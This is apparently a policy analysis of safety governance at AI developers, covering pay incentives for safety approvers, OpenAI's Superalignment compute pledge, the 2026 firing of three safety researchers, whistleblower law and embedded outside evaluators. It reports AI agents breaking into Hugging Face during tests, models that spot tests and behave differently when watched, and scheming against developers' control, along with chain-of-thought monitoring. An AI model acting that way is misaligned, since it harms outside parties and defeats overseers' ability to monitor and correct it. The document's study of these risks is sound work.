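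The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for its Responsible Scaling Officer. The researchers did not credit OpenAI or Google DeepMind with such an officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto.

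These scores measure published commitments, not practice. A company with a strong risk officer could score zero if its framework doesn't mention her, and a company that ignores its risk officer could score well. The researchers acknowledge this, and that scoring involves judgment. They also note that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their criteria follow a model of risk management that SaferAI staff had helped to develop, so a company with a different but sensible approach might score badly. Anthropic's score of 75 per cent also predates its rewrite of the policy in February 2026. A high score for describing the officer's job is little evidence that she is protected from dismissal for doing it.

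Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. That matters most where an approver shares in management's decisions. Anthropic's current policy partly fills this gap by requiring the company to hire an outside party about once a year to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer might discover that the officer never signed a required approval, but would not necessarily catch an approval she should have refused, because the review covers procedure and not the substance of the decisions.

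## Pay and budgets of AI safety staff

A safety officer who judges an AI developer's launches probably owns part of the company, because start-ups rarely have much cash and pay staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares). She also depends on the company for the processors she needs to test its models.

### How staff turn equity into money

Much of the equity at Anthropic is in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. They usually vest over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses the unvested options. On 30 September 2026, holders of Anthropic's options had paper gains of $119 billion, about $73 billion of it on vested options, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). They could buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November for $83.

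Anthropic has not disclosed how this wealth is divided among its staff, or how much its safety staff hold. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimates that about 600 employees other than the founders have at least $100 million each. 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* cites a CNN report that 96 per cent of staff have more than $1 million. These figures come from models and could be very inaccurate, but a safety approver without a large stake would be unusual.

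OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so staff who want to sell their shares mostly have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold shares worth $6.6 billion, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*, reports that OpenAI later bought back about $7 billion of shares with its own money, at a valuation of $852 billion.

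Anthropic's staff can now sell their shares on the stock market, but only in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35 per cent after the company's next results. After that, most must commit to the price, amount and date of a sale at least 30 days ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The founders cannot sell most of their shares for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. They include Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024.

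### What a refusal costs

A hypothetical approver holds $5 million of equity and expects that delaying a launch would cut the company's value by 2 per cent. She would therefore expect to lose $100,000 by refusing to approve the launch. A colleague with $100 million of equity would expect to lose $2 million.

Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The 2 per cent figure is harder to establish. Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day and fell by as much as 10 per cent before the market opened on the next, so an approver might never find out what her refusal had cost. But she bases her decision on the cost she expects, which she can easily estimate.

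If the company pays her only a fixed cash salary, the delay doesn't directly reduce her pay. She still needs the salary, so she needs protection from dismissal. The company would also have to find someone willing to give up the stock her colleagues receive, or pay her a lot of cash instead.

Selling her equity on appointment has the same effect. With the $5 million in a diversified fund, a 2 per cent fall in her employer's value costs her almost nothing. But if the company keeps giving her stock, the problem returns. After one new award of $1 million, the same delay would cost her $20,000. She would also need permission to sell everything at once. Under Anthropic's schedule, assuming a steady share price, selling 10 per cent would reduce the cost of refusing from $100,000 to $90,000, and selling another 35 per cent would reduce it to $55,000.

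Suppose a safety officer's $5 million in equity vests in four years, and the company can claw all of it back if a model she approved causes a serious incident. Suppose also that refusing to approve a model would delay its release and lower the share price. If the price recovers before her equity vests, refusing costs her nothing. If it doesn't, refusing costs her $100,000. At a 1 per cent chance of an incident, approving would cost her $50,000 on average, so she would still be better off approving. The two losses are equal when the chance is 2 per cent.

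However, late vesting also gives more power to whoever can dismiss her. If she forfeits unvested shares when she leaves, a 10 per cent chance of being dismissed for a refusal costs her $500,000 on average, five times as much as the delay. Resigning in protest would cost her the full $5 million. Hill's chief executive told CNN that Anthropic's staff had rarely left, because they knew what they would be giving up.

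A contract can reduce what an employee loses if she is dismissed. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, receives 12 months' salary and some additional vesting if the company dismisses him without cause, according to Financial Express. A similar clause for a safety approver could cover all of her unvested shares.

### Whether equity makes her more careful

Equity also gives AI safety staff who grant approvals something to lose in a disaster, as deferred shares do for bank risk officers. A colleague on a fixed salary has less to lose because they can find another job.

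Owning shares can give a safety officer too little reason to delay a dangerous launch, because she can't lose more than she owns. Suppose she holds $5 million in shares and would lose $100,000 by delaying. The launch has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage to other people and makes her shares worthless. The expected damage to others is $1 billion, but her own expected loss is $50,000, which is less than she would lose by delaying. In the worst cases, where the accident might kill her too, the shares add nothing to her existing reasons to prevent it.

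The company's value may also hold up after a serious incident. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's buyback still valued the company at $852 billion, the same as in March, so employees who sold in the buyback lost nothing from the incident. This is limited evidence, because OpenAI had tied the price to its March funding round and no open market set it.

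Equity therefore makes an approver care about risks to the company, which AI developers already employ plenty of people to do. Fixed pay or an early sale of her shares looks better for risks to everyone else, even though it leaves her with no financial reason to be careful.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees who choose most of the company's directors as "financially disinterested", and the trust's chair receives a fixed fee. But outside directors, including the two on the board's safety and risk committee, will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock from 2027. About three quarters of their basic pay will be in shares of the company whose risks they oversee.

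Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has even more money at stake. He received a package of nearly $18 million in 2025, according to Financial Express. Less than 4 per cent of it was salary. Some of his stock could vest only once the company's listing took effect, so a safety problem that delayed the listing would have delayed that part of his pay.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI could take back former employees' vested equity, which is supposed to be theirs permanently. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI could reclaim their vested equity if they broke the agreement or acknowledged that the clause existed. The company told employees that they would also lose it if they refused to sign.

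Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and promised to correct the paperwork for any former employee who asked. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, removed the clause from its standard exit papers, and released most of the people who had signed it.

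The clause had an effect even though OpenAI never used it, so its non-use is a weaker defence than it sounds. Some of the people who spoke to Kahn about OpenAI's safety work insisted on anonymity because they were afraid of losing vested equity. For the hypothetical approver, speaking publicly after leaving would have put $5 million at risk, 50 times the cost of refusing the launch.

The dispute also bears on clawbacks for safety incidents. A company that can take back an approver's equity for approving a dangerous model might also use that power to punish her for being uncooperative. To prevent this, the contract would have to define an incident narrowly and let someone other than the chief executive decide whether to take back the equity.

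### Why computing power matters as much as money

An approver who is short of processors can't always rent them elsewhere, because a developer has good security reasons to keep an unreleased model on its own machines. She therefore needs a share of the company's own processors, however large her budget is.

Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing power than it has, and that it runs its processors as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It did not disclose how it divides them. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion in revenue, almost $7 for every dollar spent. At that rate, a safety test that used $1 million of computing power could displace nearly $7 million of sales. If the processors came from research instead,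 the test would displace less revenue but delay a research team's work.

Outside assessors also depend on developers for computing power. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI supplies the computing power Apollo Research uses to test OpenAI's models.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and publicly promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team.

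Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received anything close to this. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which executives reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra processors between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned them down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

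Leike wrote after resigning in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OODA Loop relayed a similar account from a member of the team. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Most of the sources were anonymous, but their accounts match Leike's public statement.

The wording of the pledge made it easy for OpenAI to fall short of it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI had also based the 20 per cent on the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If its computing power had since grown tenfold, the full amount pledged would have been only 2 per cent of the new total.

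The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. This figure is hard to interpret because it may be a share of OpenAI's growing total rather than its July 2023 total. If so, the team might have been closer to receiving what it was promised than the figure suggests. But Kahn's sources used the July 2023 total and still found the team far short. The age of the hardware also matters because older processors take longer to run the same test.

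Five of the sources said the team's shortage of processors got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at the company, while one said the team had been short from the start. Several said Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about processors. If so, the team's budget depended on his standing with the executives, whatever the company had promised in public.

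The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. In May 2024, after both leaders had left, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. The company planned to fold the work into its wider research, according to Goldman (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they wanted more emphasis on testing models already in development. That is a defensible research choice, but disbanding the team left nobody to claim the rest of the 20 per cent.

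### Safety teams and budgets since 2024

More safety researchers left OpenAI that summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including John Schulman, another co-founder. OpenAI later dissolved its AGI Readiness team after its leader, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it closed its six-person Mission Alignment team after 16 months, according to the Intelligibberish blog post *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*.

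Closing a safety team doesn't necessarily end its work, and researchers spread through a company may learn about problems earlier. But they have to request processors through teams that have other goals. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced new monitoring of its most capable models in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this would add about 20 per cent in computing power. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the figure is the extra computing power OpenAI needs to watch a model while it runs, as a percentage of what the model itself uses. It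 does not fulfil the old 20 per cent pledge. Detectors that need little computing power scan the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to AI agents that investigate further. If OpenAI monitored 30 per cent of its computing in this way, the overhead would be 6 per cent of the total.

This spending is in one respect more secure than the Superalignment team's budget. OpenAI requires monitoring for certain kinds of training and testing, so the monitoring budget grows with the work and nobody has to request it each quarter. A developer could provide for an approver's tests in the same way, by reserving processors for them whenever it schedules a large training run. OpenAI's 20 per cent covers only monitoring of the company's own models, so an approver who wanted to run a different test would still have to ask for processors.

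## The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in 2026

On or just before 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. They believe it fired them for raising safety concerns and working closely with outsiders. None of them had the power to approve or block a launch, but the case tests how well the law protects safety staff an AI developer wants to remove.

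### The researchers' work

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can reveal that a model is planning something its developers don't want. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve this evidence, and Wang was a co-author, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article from 23 October. Balesni and Korbak had not yet joined OpenAI.

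In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

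Korbak's job included dealing with outsiders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company allowed a limited inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access.

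In July, Wang and more than a thousand other employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for slower AI development.

### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI started looking for the source of the story. Later that month its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set messages in their chats with Greenblatt to disappear.

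About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October, the day the Journal first reported the dismissals.

The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had needed that access for earlier work and had asked OpenAI to remove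 it almost a year before. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information.

### The letter and OpenAI's response

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied being the source of The Information's story. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers keep talking openly to outside colleagues. They also asked for clear rules on how employees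 may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI had already answered the letter in a memo to staff on 7 October, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. In the memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. On 9 October it said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

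Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that three different explanations at three simultaneous meetings looked like pretexts. The differences aren't conclusive, because an investigator who goes through several people's phones and records may find a different offence in each case. The researchers also say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they were accused of mishandling, which is harder to explain. OpenAI's explanation about Wang is especially unclear because a spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

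OpenAI may also have good reasons for saying so little, since a company can have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to publish what it knows about former employees, as Mowshowitz concedes despite mostly siding with the researchers. The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because they might have cleared or incriminated the researchers. Korbak calls using disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that the use of Signal was not its only reason for the dismissals.

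OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he had taken security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong, whereas Korbak says he got no details.

### What remains unknown

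OpenAI has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, or whether the company found the source of the Astra story. It also hasn't said whether any director approved the dismissals beforehand. The researchers say board members knew about their outside contacts. If those directors had no say in the decision, OpenAI may have fired the three without hearing from the people best able to confirm their account.

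On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Sam Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked for a reply by 13 November but, as members of the minority party, could not compel one. OpenAI does not appear to have published a response.

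By the start of December there was no public sign of a lawsuit by the researchers or a review by OpenAI's board. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over the Hugging Face attack, not the dismissals. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state claims that the company tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general blames the attack on the company's culture, so the state's lawyers might obtain records of how OpenAI treated employees who warned it about those tests.

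### Whom SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from retaliating against some employees who report dangers. It protects staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). An engineer in another department who reported the same danger would have to rely on other laws. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that legislators narrowed eligibility through late amendments.

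Korbak probably qualifies because he helped investigate a serious incident. Balesni and Wang also worked on safety teams, but a court would have to look at their actual duties.

SB 53 protects two kinds of disclosure. An employee can report that the developer has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but she doesn't have to be right.

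SB 53 also protects her only if she reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. A private evaluator such as METR is none of these, so an employee who told METR about a catastrophic danger would have no protection under SB 53 for that conversation, even if the company had invited METR in. Federal trade secret law has a similar gap. It protects people who confidentially give secrets to government officials or lawyers to report a suspected violation of law, but not people who give them to evaluators.

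The researchers' internal warnings would be a better basis for a claim. Korbak says he spent months raising concerns that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and Balesni took his proposal to a senior executive. These warnings could qualify if they went to someone with the necessary authority. But it would be difficult to show a "specific and substantial" danger, because a design that makes future models harder to monitor could make many kinds of accident more likely without pointing to a particular one.

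Casar's letter, citing The New York Times, says that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This case is more straightforward because the warning concerned a particular activity and went to people who could change it. To be protected, the employees would still have needed reasonable cause to expect a catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the attack itself fell outside the law, and the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake.

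### What an employee can win

SB 53 sets the same burden of proof as the rules supporting section 50.7 for nuclear workers. Once an employee shows that her protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove it would have fired her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and can make the developer pay her legal fees if she wins.

Under that burden, once the researchers had linked their internal warnings to their dismissals, OpenAI could no longer rely on a general statement about sensitive information. It would have to produce evidence of what they did, though a judge might keep technical details secret. If OpenAI could prove that they had leaked the design of Astra, it would probably win, because SB 53 doesn't protect a leaker from dismissal just because she also raised safety concerns.

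Employees whom SB 53 leaves out can use an older California law, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects people who report suspected violations of the law, including to a supervisor. It does not cover reports of every danger that is legal. An engineer sued for retaliation in June 2026, saying that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns about its Grok model, according to Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*.

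Neither California law protects employees nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley and six colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade legislators that AI workers needed such a law. A group of AI company employees had argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many AI risks are not yet regulated.

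The bill would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. An employee could ask the Department of Labor for reinstatement and double back pay. But the bill would protect only reports to regulators, Congress or the employer, so contact with a private evaluator would still be unprotected. The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026. In late October, Casar and his colleagues were still asking Altman to commit voluntarily to some of its requirements.

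### Going to court afterwards or to the board first

Like section 50.7, all these laws help an employee mainly after she is dismissed, whereas a rule requiring the board's prior approval makes the executive justify the dismissal to the board beforehand.

Suppose a safety approver refuses to sign off on a launch planned for Friday, and the chief executive fires her on Wednesday. Under a ban on retaliation, she can hire a lawyer and ask a judge to reinstate her. Even a quick ruling will probably come too late to affect the launch. She may win the case two years later, after the model has been in use for most of that time.

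If the board has to approve a safety officer's removal, she keeps her post until the directors meet and agree to dismiss her. The chief executive has to persuade them, so she doesn't have to prove why he wants her gone. At OpenAI, a week passed between the phone checks and the dismissals, which would have given the Safety and Security Committee time to ask for the evidence and question the directors whom the researchers say they had consulted.

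Prior approval can also fail because directors may accept an executive's account too readily, as the non-executives at HBOS might have done if Paul Moore's dismissal had come to them for a vote. A company that suspects an officer of leaking also can't leave her with access to its secrets until the next board meeting. It could suspend her on full pay and let a deputy use her powers in the meantime, provided the chief executive couldn't choose the deputy at that point.

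A board could not reasonably vote on every dismissal at a company with thousands of employees. Requiring the board's approval before a dismissal suits an approver and perhaps a few of her senior staff. Korbak, Balesni and Wang would probably still have had to rely on a ban on retaliation.

### The effect on an approver

An approver needs researchers like these three to tell her when a test has gone wrong or a new design will make a model harder to monitor. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. His account is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear is plausible whichever side is right about the dismissals. Until employees know which conduct OpenAI punished, cautious ones may avoid anything they think could have been the reason.

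The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. It has not done so. METR and three other evaluators signed agreements with the company in November, although Mowshowitz considers the terms weaker than Altman had promised.

A developer could reduce the fear by writing down which outside organisations its safety staff may talk to, what they may share and which channels they must use. Had OpenAI done this, Korbak could have pointed to written permission for his conversations with Greenblatt, or OpenAI could have pointed to the rule he broke.

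## Outside evaluators placed inside AI developers

METR, the nonprofit that Tomek Korbak dealt with at OpenAI, has since signed an agreement to study the company's models from the inside. OpenAI and Anthropic both promised in September 2026 to host embedded evaluators of this kind. The developer's executives cannot fire an evaluator over her findings, because she works for someone else. But the developer still decides which records she sees and can decline to have her back.

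### The promises of September 2026

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. As a first step, he asked every frontier developer to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. He said Anthropic would do this whether or not its competitors did. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman replied on X that it was a good idea and OpenAI would do it too.

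Both companies also promised evaluators some freedom to publish. Reuters reports that Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent. The comparison fits the evaluators' access better than their authority, because they work at an AI developer by invitation, while Silicon Valley Bank could not have asked the Federal Reserve to leave. President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September. It includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how the evaluation should work.

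### Why tests of a finished model come late

Outsiders were testing models long before these promises. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions before launch since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. But developers usually called in outside reviewers when training was complete and launch was close, as TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains. Testing this late leaves little time to fix problems and misses what a model does inside the company before launch. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own security tests.

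Tests of a finished model can also mislead. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether AI systems deceive people, warns that some models can tell a test from real use and may behave more safely during the test. A model that could both recognise tests and deceive people might pass every test and then act differently after launch, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help much. Apollo concludes that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

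Evaluators can learn some things from training records that they can't learn from tests. Suppose a model lets its operators switch it off in every test. It may have learned to accept being switched off, or its developer may have trained it to do well on those particular tests. John Steidley of Palisade Research argues that outsiders can tell these cases apart only if they see the training data and logs.

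Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess the training run itself. Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claim that its training did not reward deception, because the developer won't publish the training data. An independent assessor could study the data in confidence and publish only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn, but argues that detecting scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it, takes different skills from building models, and that one group of specialists could serve several developers. The arrangement would work only if such assessments became normal across the industry. Apollo would benefit if they did, but its argument applies no matter who does them.

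At OpenAI, Apollo will organise its assessment around four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement. In plainer words, they are:

- Training did not give the models a reason to subvert their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

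Apollo plans two public reports covering its methods, its conclusions and any questions it couldn't assess. Because the claims are separate, Apollo can support one and reject another, and readers can see which. However, Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, so a danger outside them could go unexamined. The third claim will be especially hard to establish because it requires evidence that something never happened, and Apollo will depend heavily on OpenAI's records.

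### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose its first embedded evaluator six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty's staff will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic promised the evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow decisions about launches, and talk to its employees. It also admitted that many details were unsettled and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

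Anthropic pays Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

Accenture already had other business with Anthropic. The two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. Under those conditions, developers should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds.

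Accenture appears to fail the second condition. Even if Faculty's staff are scrupulous, a damaging report could cost their parent company more than the evaluation contract. The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would still depend on AI developers as a group.

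Anthropic has also discussed embedded evaluation with METR, which would fund the work itself. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR recently assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, and METR approved the final text.

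Anthropic did not announce that Faculty could delay a launch. The company said it would keep training and releasing models while it worked with evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that by November the company had begun working with embedded evaluators.

### OpenAI's four agreements

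On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said that, depending on the evaluation, they would see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained models.

Apollo will send six researchers to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026),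 an NPR report. An engineer whom OpenAI hasn't approved therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence, whereas an engineer at a nuclear plant could do so in the resident inspector's private office.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, training in which a model learns from rewards. It will search for failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. In October, METR had proposed a broader assessment, ideally with nearly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The two also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test how well OpenAI monitors its models.

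Transluce will examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in training, to find what they miss. It can use only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire's position is closer to a contractor's. It will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, but it will also publish some findings. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but Goodfire may still find it awkward to criticise a company that might make another offer.

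It is unclear whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. METR's policy of refusing developers' money presumably applies at OpenAI too. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, and Apollo's *Scheming research* lists a July assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. Earlier work gives Apollo useful knowledge of the company, but also a reason to stay on good terms with it.

OpenAI did not announce that any of the four would have the right to delay training or a launch. Apollo hasn't said when its pilot will start, so OpenAI could release a model before Apollo has reported on it.

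These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to talk to more employees.

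Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the pledge but still welcomes the agreements, because the assessors are credible and OpenAI let them in voluntarily. Their access should be enough to test a specific claim against training data, but it is less suited to finding problems they have not thought of, which might come up in an unplanned conversation or an internal message.

### The dispute over publication

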